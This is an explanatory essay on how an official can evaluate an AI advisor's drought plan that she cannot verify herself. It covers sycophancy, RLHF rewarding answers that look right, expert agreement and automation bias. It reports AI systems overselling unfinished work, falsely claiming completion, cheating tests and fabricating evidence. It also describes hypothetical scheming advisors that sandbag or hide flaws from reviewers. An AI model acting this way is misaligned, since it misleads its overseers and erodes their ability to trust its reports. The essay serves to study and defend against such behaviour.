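# Evaluating an AI advisor's proposals when the evaluator cannot verify them

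## The problem: advice that its reader cannot check

An AI advisor is an AI system that produces a proposal, such as a plan, a regulation or a research result, and argues for it. The evaluator is the person or body that must accept or reject the proposal. Evaluation becomes difficult when the advisor knows more than the evaluator, because the evaluator can no longer work out the right answer and compare the proposal with it. Patients and legal clients have long been in this position with doctors and lawyers. They manage partly because they know a good deal about how people become doctors and lawyers and what happens to those who give bad advice. Evaluators have much less of this background knowledge about AI systems.

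Suppose the head of a regional water authority asks an AI system for a plan to get the region through a ten-year drought. The system has outperformed every hydrologist, engineer and economist on her staff in every test the authority has set. Its plan is four hundred pages long. It raises water prices, takes two reservoirs out of service for repair in a particular order, and requires the farmers of one valley to change crops.

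Her staff can confirm that the statutes the plan cites exist, that the budget adds up and that the reservoir capacities match the authority's records. She can question the system about any page, ask a second AI system for objections, look up how earlier advice turned out, or try the new prices in one town. But she cannot consult anyone who understands the drought better than the system does. If her chief hydrologist objects to page 212, either the system has made a mistake or the hydrologist has missed something, and the past tests favour the system. If the hydrologist finds page 212 convincing, that is weaker support than it sounds, because of how developers train such systems. She can go wrong by accepting a mistaken or harmful plan (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a good one while the drought continues.

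Each part of the plan is hard for her to check for a different reason. An economist on her staff could rebuild the pricing model in three weeks, but the council votes on Friday. A later vote would solve that problem. Nobody on the staff could assess the groundwater chapter alone, but they might manage with an outside specialist, or with AI tools that split the argument into small steps and point to the doubtful ones. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods in which AI helps a weaker evaluator judge a stronger system's work. The order of the reservoir repairs may be even harder to check. If the system derived it from a pattern in millions of sensor readings that matches no concept in hydrology, there may be no argument she could follow, even with help.

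Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, warn that advanced AI work may be impossible for its readers to check because it rests on alien concepts or on rules of thumb drawn from vast amounts of data. How far help can extend a reader's ability to check such work is an open question. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that a giant team of ordinary crowd workers could assess a new piece of string theory, even with the task cut into small pieces and AI systems debating the relevant points in front of them. He adds that human string theorists might be in a similar position towards superhuman string theory.

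How well a reader can check advice also depends on the kind of question. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria of success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to say exactly how. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without supporting evidence. The drought plan mixes these kinds of task. Checking that the budget adds up is crisp, but predicting whether the valley's farmers will comply for ten years is fuzzy, and an experienced official could be confident about it and wrong. Even for crisp tasks, researchers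 dispute how much easier checking is than solving.

### Four ways a proposal can be bad

Suppose the authority adopts the plan, which relies on a rainfall figure, and the region then runs short of water. The system may have misread a dataset, or it may have chosen an optimistic figure because the official mentioned that she hoped to keep every farm open. The figure may be accurate for an average year, which is what she asked about, when the danger was in the driest year. Or the system may have chosen the figure to make the plan fail. The written plan would look the same in every case, but a different precaution would have caught each fault.

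Ordinary checking works against honest error. Staff can recompute a random sample of figures or compare them with an independent forecast, and they have a fair chance of finding a mistake because nobody has hidden it. But AI systems may not err where people do. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research system that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and saves it as "scheming_test.py", and the file name alerts the model under test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer would be unlikely to look for it. A second opinion from a system with the same training data also helps less, since both systems may make the same mistake.

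When an answer is shaped to please the evaluator, her favourable reaction is part of the problem. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. In the narrow sense, it means affirming a user's belief even when it conflicts with the facts. Carlsmith uses the word more broadly, for content that plays to the biases and flaws of an evaluation process. The official can guard against the narrow kind by keeping her hopes out of the request and asking for the case both for and against the plan.

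The wider kind includes work that only looks finished, and her silence about her hopes would not help with that. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often oversold their work on large tasks that were hard to check, skipping the trickier parts and claiming to be done. Other AI systems he used as reviewers sometimes accepted the misleading write-ups. He attributes this mainly to habits that paid off in training, and doubts that it reflects intentional sabotage. His evidence is his own experience of pushing the models near their limits, which is not typical use. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that this exact behaviour will be much rarer within a year, but that something similar will very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to assess. The developers' own figures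 show similar behaviour in extreme cases. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed completion in 29% of samples.

Checking an answer, however thoroughly, will not reveal that it answers the wrong question. Suppose the official asked for a plan to keep the reservoirs full, and the plan does so by driving farmers to unmetered wells. Every statement about the reservoirs is true. To find the fault, she has to examine her request, and perhaps ask the well owners what they would count as success. Research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, has the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers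 therefore measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much a good score indicates about the behaviour that worries them. If the stand-in is badly chosen, even a flawless experiment can falsely reassure them.

Deliberate deception is the hardest of these faults to guard against. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, though some writers reserve the word for systems that behave well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith compares the evaluator to an employer reviewing an employee's code. The review may be good enough to catch any accidental bug and still miss bugs the employee hid on purpose. A scheming advisor could also deliberately do worse work than it is capable of, which researchers call sandbagging. A good track record would not be reassuring, because a scheming system has reason to behave well until the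 stakes are high. Random checks still have some value if the advisor cannot predict them. The official also needs evidence about the system itself and some limit on the damage if the plan is designed to cause harm.

### Why training on human approval rewards looking right

A common training method can produce a system that gives pleasing but wrong answers, even if no one intends it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains the method with a simulated figure learning to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. The figure began by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two short clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. The program estimated a reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour that best explained the person's choices, and then adjusted the figure's movements to raise the score. The cycle repeated with new pairs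 of clips, chosen from the cases where the program was least certain. The figure learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

The same researchers tried to train a robot to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The human judge rewarded this because it looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judge estimate depth. They could do this because they knew the hand was empty, but nobody at the water authority has that kind of knowledge about the drought plan.

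Developers of language models apply the same cycle to written answers, in what is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between an answer's correctness, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and the score it gets from an automatic stand-in for that person. Training uses only the automatic score. In their experiments with small models, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while correctness barely changed. Models that answered questions about a text learned to cherry-pick or fabricate supporting evidence. Models that wrote programs learned to produce partly wrong code that passed the evaluators' own tests. The researchers had based the training score for programs on the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate what evaluators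 tended to check, which makes the programming result less surprising.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human feedback concentrates the remaining errors among those that people do not notice. To use invented figures, suppose that a long document contains 100 errors before training and that reviewers would notice 80 of them. If training removes 90% of the noticeable errors, 28 errors remain, and reviewers would notice 8 of them. The document is much better, but review now catches only 29% of its errors, down from 80%.

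Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. In the idealised version of RLHF they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the training pressure, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model initially endorses the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than every correction, the share of agreeing answers rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If the starting share is 1%, it reaches only about 3% at β = 1, so a model that rarely endorses the belief at the start changes little. Training amplifies an existing bias in the reward, which Shapira and colleagues trace to human raters who favour answers that agree with the user.

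Researchers now dispute whether this is the main source of sycophancy. A language model first learns from general text, which produces a base model, then usually from example answers, and only then from RLHF or similar preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage and found sycophancy mostly in place before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two habits with different origins. Every base model they tested already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The habit of abandoning an answer when the user merely objects was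 largely absent from base models but present in every model with later training. Yang and colleagues did see base models give way often, perhaps because the objections in their tests escalated to justifications and citations.

People may also favor validating answers less than the simple story suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human comparisons. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

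These results concern agreement with the user, so they do not undermine the argument about errors that survive review, which applies wherever the training signal comes from fallible human judgement. For the water authority, they suggest that an advisor may still be deferential after its developer has fixed the preference training, and that the rank of anyone whose opinion appears in the request could sway the answer.

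### Judging the proposal and judging its source

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the proposal itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. His first example is a string theory textbook. A reader can check its accuracy by working through its claims and trying to understand them, which is output-focused, or by looking into the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review behind it, which is process-focused. Someone who knows no physics can only do the second, but may still reach a well-founded judgment.

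Most real judgements mix the two, as in his example of a police investigator who hears Bob's detailed, consistent account of the night of a murder. She believes it partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she thinks Bob could hardly make up a story like that. A superintelligence could, so the detail supports Bob's innocence only in combination with a belief about his ability to make up such a story.

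In probability theory, the story's weight as evidence is the ratio between how likely an innocent Bob is to tell it and how likely a guilty Bob is to tell it. If an innocent Bob would give such an account 80% of the time and a guilty Bob could produce it 5% of the time, the ratio is 16, and an investigator who started at even odds should end up 94% confident that he is innocent. If a guilty Bob could also produce it 80% of the time, the ratio for the same story is 1, and she should stay at 50%.

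The drought plan's length, its consistency and the system's ready answers to every question lose their value as evidence in the same way. They would count for a lot from a human hydrologist, who would probably stumble somewhere if the plan were bad. But if the system could produce them equally well for a bad plan, they give the official little reason for confidence. Facts outside the system's control still count as evidence, such as whether the statutes exist and whether the reservoir capacities match the records.

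As output-focused evidence gets weaker, the evaluator has to rely more on knowledge of the source, which is harder to get for AI systems. Carlsmith observes that people who review a colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague is mostly trying to do good work. They rely on this evidence without having to establish it each time. If the official reads the AI system's plan just as carefully as she used to read her hydrologists' plans, she has weaker grounds for accepting it.

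## Working out which parts of a proposal can be checked

The official has four hundred pages to judge before Friday's vote. Her staff could confirm some of the plan's claims in an hour, even if the system needed a huge search to arrive at them. Other claims are only a sentence long, but nobody could confirm them in a year. So before anyone starts checking, she should sort the claims by how someone could check them.

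### Why checking can be easier than solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 might divide by each prime in turn, and would succeed at the 24th, 89. Confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but recovering the pair from the product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this. Wei uses the more familiar example of Sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The solver has to try many candidates, while the checker only has to confirm that the finished grid keeps the printed clues and that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits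 1 to 9.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly with the right evidence. Let x be a question, such as whether a given puzzle has a solution, and let w be a possible piece of evidence, such as a completed grid. A problem is in NP if there is a fixed test V such that the answer to each question x is yes exactly when some w passes V(x, w). The evidence must be short and the test must be quick, meaning that the length of w and the running time of V grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without evidence. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P is smaller than NP, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

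The definition guarantees short evidence only when the answer is yes. A delivery firm can show that its route is under 400 kilometres by adding up the legs. To show that no shorter route exists, it has to rule out all the others, and 20 stops allow about 6 × 10^16 different round trips. Clever methods reduce the search, but no known method is quick for every map. It is therefore much easier to check that a plan is within a set limit than to check that it is the best possible.

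A more serious limit is that someone must be able to write down V. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a drought plan treats a valley's farmers fairly, so the theory of NP does not apply to that question.

A checker with the solver's abilities can always solve the problem again and compare answers, so checking is never much harder for them than solving. This argument doesn't apply to the official, who asked the system for a plan because she lacks its abilities.

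### The dispute over research and advice

AI researchers disagree about how far the gap between checking and solving extends beyond puzzles. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, called "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle that holds across many domains, including alignment research. He gives this as one reason for handing such research to AI systems. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he used software as an example. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if a second AI system points to a possible bug, they can decide much more easily whether it is one.

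Others who defend the principle point to mathematics, physics and computer science, where people can recognise a good result far more easily than produce one, often without a formal statement of what they were looking for. They also argue from ordinary experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. They accept that the gap shrinks when a question rests on complicated judgements, and some of them place alignment research somewhere in the middle. Leike does not think that people could spot every bad alignment proposal by themselves, and places his hope in people who have AI help.

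In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth takes the other side, and traces most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, to this question. He thinks that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find faults that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to remove. Manufacturers have little reason to remove faults that buyers do not notice. He expects research delegated to AI systems to go wrong in the same way.

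Wentworth also thinks that the theory of NP has misled people. NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. As he puts it, the theory supports the much less impressive claim that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

#### A program that halts

Another of Wentworth's counterexamples comes from the theory of computation. Some programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Even for some short programs, nobody knows the answer. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since the eighteenth century whether such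 a number exists.

The obvious objection is that the example compares writing one program with judging all programs. An evaluator only has to judge the program in front of her. The one that prints "hello" contains no loops, so she can see that it halts as easily as its author can. If she can't follow a program, she can ask for a simpler one. Similarly, if she asked for a pile of sand more than six inches high and received one of 6.0000001 inches, she would need very precise instruments to check it, but she could just ask for a taller one.

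Sending back work that the evaluator doesn't understand seems right, but it only helps when she realises she hasn't understood it. An author who wanted to fool her would choose a program that looked certain to halt but didn't. A system that has learned from human approval might do the same without intending to fool her.

Some individual claims are also easier to make than to check. Anyone with a computer can multiply two enormous primes and say that the result has exactly two prime factors. A reader who sees only the result would probably have to factor it to be sure, but if the author also supplies the two primes, the claim is easy to check. The official can likewise ask for evidence with each claim and treat a claim without it as unfinished. If the evidence is too long to read, one option is an interactive proof, in which the reader questions the author.

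#### Choosing a refrigerator

In Wentworth's example of buying a refrigerator, no amount of evidence from the proposal's author would help. Wentworth wants to know which refrigerator is best according to his own long-term values. He does not know how to write a test for this, even if he could consult a perfect simulation of himself, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses matches those values exactly. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was the best, he could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values.

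One reader replied under Wentworth's post that the refrigerator example has nothing to do with NP. Some well-defined problems, such as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, are outside NP as far as anyone knows. Anyone can still describe a slow method for that problem, which is to try every combination and count, whereas nobody can describe any method, slow or fast, for the refrigerator. The reader is right that the example doesn't show how much computation one task takes compared with another, but it still describes the official's position well when the advisor claims that its plan is best for the region.

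Other readers answered that buyers do not need the best refrigerator, only one that fits the kitchen and keeps food cold, and that checking this is much easier than building a refrigerator. Similarly, it is easier to sit in a chair and find it comfortable than to make one. Wentworth replied that he had sat at a desk until his neck hurt, and worked out only later that he had been holding his neck at an awkward angle to see the screen. He grants that every product has some important properties that are easy to check, but objects that these rarely include all the important ones. He adds that a single property people could not verify would be enough to block delegation to a dangerous AI system if their survival depended on that property.

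Some of his critics say they never claimed that checking was easy, only that it was easier than doing the work. Both sides can be right. If devising a drought plan takes forty expert-years and checking it takes four, checking takes a tenth of the work, but the official still can't finish it by Friday. The comparison matters most to someone deciding whether to delegate, and she has already delegated. She needs to know whether the checks she can do in time would expose a serious fault.

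#### How many convincing proposals are right?

Sceptics also make a counting argument. Suppose that 2^200 possible documents would convince a reviewer, and that 2^100 of these are correct. A convincing document picked at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct. More careful review would shrink the convincing set, perhaps to 2^150, but most of those documents would still be wrong.

The same count applies to human authors, yet they often write convincing proposals that are also correct. This is because they mostly try to work out what is true and write it down, rather than picking at random from everything that would convince a reader. So the count alone can't settle whether a convincing proposal is correct, because that depends heavily on how the author arrived at it. If training has selected a system's answers only for convincing people, a random pick from convincing proposals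 is a closer description of how the system arrives at its own.

### Claims that nothing is wrong

Wei's other example is a website like Instagram. Writing the code takes a team of engineers years, but it takes little time to check whether the parts a visitor can see work. Checking for security holes is much harder, because a successful break-in proves that a hole exists but even a thousand failed attempts don't prove that there are none. The defender has to close every hole because an attacker can concentrate all his effort on one.

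A random check is much more likely to find widespread mistakes than a single fatal flaw. Suppose a plan contains 1,000 statements, and 5% of them contain ordinary mistakes. If the official's staff check 60 statements at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the plan instead has one fatal flaw, contained in a single statement, the same sample has a 6% chance of including it.

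Software engineers have tools that prove properties of code. Wentworth imagines paying a contractor to write part of an app, then using such a tool to check that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. He would first have to express what he wants in a formal language, which he thinks would take at least as much work as writing the code. Even then, he expects that security experts would distrust the assumptions built into the tool.

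Cryptography offers evidence both for and against the idea that checking a proposal is easier than producing it. Nobody has proved that AES, the most widely used cipher, is secure. Experts trust it because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and because cryptographers had already spent decades learning which attacks to try. Learning to recognise a good cipher arguably took more effort than designing AES. But once someone finds an attack, others can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it.

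Defenders of Leike's principle build on that last point by suggesting that evaluators ask for flaws, because a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm. A critic who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody follows the explanation. In contests where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, lay readers can often recognise the tricks quickly once somebody points them out. Sceptics answer that a flaw too obscure to recognise even after an explanation would probably not end up in anyone's collection of examples, so the lack of such examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. When the critic stops finding flaws, the official still has to judge whether the critic has missed any.

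The same problem arises outside software. A new water charge gives every large user a reason to look for ways to avoid it, so the claim that nobody can avoid it resembles the claim that a program has no security holes. The claim that a plan leaves out nothing important has the same form, even when there is no adversary. The official could confirm an omission if someone named it, but she has little to check if she is told only that nothing is missing.

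When part of a proposal is hard to check, sometimes the best response is to change the design. Many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. Instead, they accept a simpler format that leaves less room for harm. Visitors lose some freedom, but the site's owners no longer have to inspect every post. Similarly, an official who cannot check a complicated set of exemptions could ask for a plan without them.

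### How the subject affects the check

The plan draws on accounting, hydrology, economics and ethics, and people have been much better at settling disputes in some of these fields than in others. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He calls work that people judge by a precise measurement "number go up". His example is a language model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Despite the label, researchers want this number to fall, and they can see at once whether it has.

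Carlsmith calls the next category normal science, and includes physics, biology and mathematics. Here people ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret the result, and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of reaching agreement on them. He credits this to formal methods, such as mathematical proof, and constant contact with experiments. Fields that lack these tend to struggle. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

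In conceptual research, such as philosophy, long-range forecasting and some political debate, people can only think and argue about a claim. Carlsmith believes this has produced some progress, but has also left much more disagreement unresolved than in the sciences. Philosophers agree fairly well on which work is good, but much less on which answers are right.

A claim's category depends on which tests are available, not on the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. It also matters when a test becomes available. A forecast for the tenth year of a drought has a true answer, but nobody can check it until ten years after the vote. Claims can change category, as some early arguments about deceptive AI systems did. They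 were conceptual when people made them and became testable as the systems improved.

Some tests take too long to be useful. Another reader of Wentworth's post listed technologies that looked good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Their problems sometimes took decades to find.

Even when a proposal clearly fails, the evaluator may not be able to tell which of its claims was wrong. Wentworth imagines a product with 100 workers, which fails if any of them makes a mistake. If, for example, each worker independently has a 1% chance of making one, the product fails 63% of the time, but a failure raises the chance that any particular worker made a mistake only from 1% to about 1.6%. Similarly, if the region ran short of water under a drought plan with a hundred interlocking measures, the authority might know that the plan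 had failed but not whether the pricing model was wrong.

Experiments can also measure the wrong thing. Published estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger include about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. One suggested explanation is that the shorter figure measures how fast the messenger drifts out of the gap between cells. Repeating the two experiments would not reveal this, because each would give the same result again. Researchers can test such an explanation once somebody proposes it, but they have no comparable test for whether everybody has overlooked one.

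The fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe can be easy for an expert to supervise and hard for everyone else, so how the official sorts the parts of a proposal will depend on whom she can hire. Bowkis and colleagues also worry more about fields where later tests cannot correct mistakes in judgement. Experiments eventually led physicists to abandon the aether, but such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

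They also warn that tasks which look crisp often contain judgement calls. When one AI system tests another for dangerous behaviour, somebody or something has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results, even though the procedure may seem routine. Similarly, somebody has to choose the cost forecasts in the drought budget before anyone can add them up.

Splitting a fuzzy question into smaller ones may leave some of them fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to the safety of another. Splitting still helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. How often this is true of alignment research is an open question.

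### Sorting a plan of six claims

Suppose the official asks for a summary of the drought plan and receives six claims. She rewrites each one, if necessary, so that it could be false even if the other five were true. Then she writes down what evidence would show it to be false, who could get that evidence, and when. If she cannot think of any, she asks the system and her staff. If they cannot either, she marks the claim as a matter of judgement.

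| Claim | What would show it to be false | When she could know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The plan costs £412 million over ten years, which is within the authority's borrowing limit. | A different total, or a lower limit in the statute | This afternoon |
| 2. With the rainfall of the driest decade on record, the repair schedule keeps the reservoirs above 30% of capacity. | A run of the authority's own reservoir model that falls below 30% | Tomorrow morning |
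| 3. No cheaper repair schedule would do the same. | A cheaper schedule that works | Whenever someone finds one, and possibly never |
| 4. A 20% price rise will cut household water use by 8%. | Records of earlier price rises, or a trial in one town | Partly now, and better in a year |
| 5. Large users will find no way round the new charges. | One method that works | Whenever someone finds one, and possibly too late |
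| 6. The plan divides the burden fairly between the towns and the valley. | Nothing that everyone would accept | Never, by measurement alone |

Checking claim 1 takes arithmetic and a lawyer's review. Claim 2 is like the finished Sudoku, because the system may have searched through millions of schedules to find this one, but her staff only have to run the model once to check it. She should write the limits of each claim beside it. The total depends on cost forecasts that somebody chose, and the next ten years may be drier than any decade on record.

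Claim 3 would be very hard to confirm as it stands, so she asks for a version that her staff can check. Suppose the schedule costs £40 million. The system might be able to show that any schedule must use certain materials and a certain amount of labour, which cost at least £38 million. If her engineers confirm those quantities and prices, she still won't know whether the schedule is the cheapest, but she will know that no alternative could save more than £2 million, which is enough for her purposes.

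She can start by checking claim 4 against the records. The claim implies that use falls by about 0.4% for every 1% rise in price. If the last 10% rise cut household use by only 1%, the system needs to explain why the fall wasn't closer to 4%. A trial in one town would give better evidence about the first year, though not about the tenth.

Claim 5 deserves the most attention, because the plan fails if large users can escape the charges. She could ask several people and other AI systems to look for ways to avoid the charges, and any way they found would be easy to confirm. If they found none, she would be somewhat reassured, depending on how skilled the searchers were. She could also ask for simpler charges with fewer exemptions, even if that version looked slightly worse on paper.

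She should not score the proposal by counting its confirmed claims. A system that could write a seriously flawed plan could still get the budget right, so a correct budget is hardly any evidence that the charges will work. She should also not spend most of the week on the claims that are easiest to check. A £2 million error in claim 3 would mean the authority had overpaid slightly, but an error in claim 5 could leave the region short of water.

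Part of claim 6 is factual. The system can list what each group would pay and how much water it would lose, and her staff can check the list. The councillors will have to judge for themselves whether the division is fair.

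## How well people judge proposals unaided

Nobody can measure whether the drought plan divides its burden fairly, so the councillors will read the relevant pages and decide. The official's staff will probably judge other parts of the plan the same way, because they cannot check everything by Friday.

### How far experts agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts agree about AI-written proposals in a field where nobody can look up the right answer. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short research proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and four researchers read each set of three. The researchers first worked alone, scoring each proposal they read from 1 to 5 and rating their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they met in pairs, discussed where they disagreed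 and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
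| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance, and discussion did not raise agreement overall. However, the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence afterwards, about a fifth of the total, matched the other pair's 68% of the time. The discussions seem to have helped, because averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement.

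The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 58 preferences. Even if these were independent, the margin of error would run from about 56% to 80%, which includes the 59% that strongly confident researchers reached before any discussion. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. Agreement also rose for the other six researchers who had such preferences, but each of them supplied eight or fewer.

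Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one did not know about earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A conversation can clear up problems like these, but it is less likely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or the 21% in which the researchers gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and feasibility.

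Agreement was higher when a researcher saw a large difference between two proposals. When a researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart after discussion, the others agreed 83% of the time, though this figure is based on 18 comparisons. Baig and colleagues built their final test from such cases, adding pairs of proposals that answered different questions and limiting how often any one proposal could appear. The test had 92 comparisons, and they estimate that experts agree on them 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

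The selection removed most of the comparisons that experts found difficult, so the 77% does not apply to ordinary reviewing. Someone who has to rank all 135 proposals must make those comparisons too.

### What agreement says about accuracy

Baig and colleagues measured whether experts agreed, not whether the proposals were good. Finding that out would require carrying out the research.

How often two reviewers agree limits their average accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better. Whenever the reviewers disagree about which one, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree 53% of the time, they disagree 47% of the time, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 76.5%. It could be as low as 23.5%, if they were both wrong every time they agreed. At 77% agreement, average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%.

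A narrower estimate needs an assumption about how reviewers make mistakes. If two reviewers are each right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 53% of the time, each is then right about 62% of the time. But shared mistakes raise agreement without making reviewers more accurate. Experts in one field have read many of the same papers and may have the same blind spots, as the physicists who believed in the aether did.

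Low agreement among evaluators can also make a comparison between AI and human authors meaningless. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to choose between AI-written proposals and paraphrased human ones. The researchers chose the AI-written proposals about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time. Coin tosses would have produced the same results, so the even split doesn't show that the proposals were equally good.

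Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind trial in December 2025. They had an AI system write 40 proposals, picked the best two, and entered them in a real selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute the better result partly to the proposal's quality and partly to the limits of quick human review.

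### What happens when people know the AI's answer

Researchers can measure accuracy directly if they use questions with known answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose questions that most people could not answer without help. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the AI system was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%.

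In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with the AI system, and then gave final answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but it would have been higher if they had always accepted the system's answers. A conversation multiplied the odds people assigned to the system's answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, which is enough to move someone from 50% to 69% confidence in a wrong answer.

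Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer after the system had started with the wrong one. In 20 of them, the system had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, the participant had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Catching contradictions would not work against an advisor that was consistently wrong or that competently deceived people.

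The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read the system's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They earned $17.50 per question, and some also received $15 for every correct answer. The group that received no further help from the system scored 74%. The other group also received a list of research questions that the system had written to help them check its answer, and scored 73%. Experts later judged that only about 40% of those research questions were likely to be useful.

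Participants were more confident in the system's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so this kind of research can make it look better.

Ten more people used only web searches and never saw the system's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the system's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to establish this.

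Psychologists distinguish two biases that could produce these results. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. The hydrologist shows this bias if he skips the groundwater chapter because the system has been right before. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as when he reads the chapter and remembers mainly the well records that fit it. A review cited by Recchia and colleagues found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to think about.

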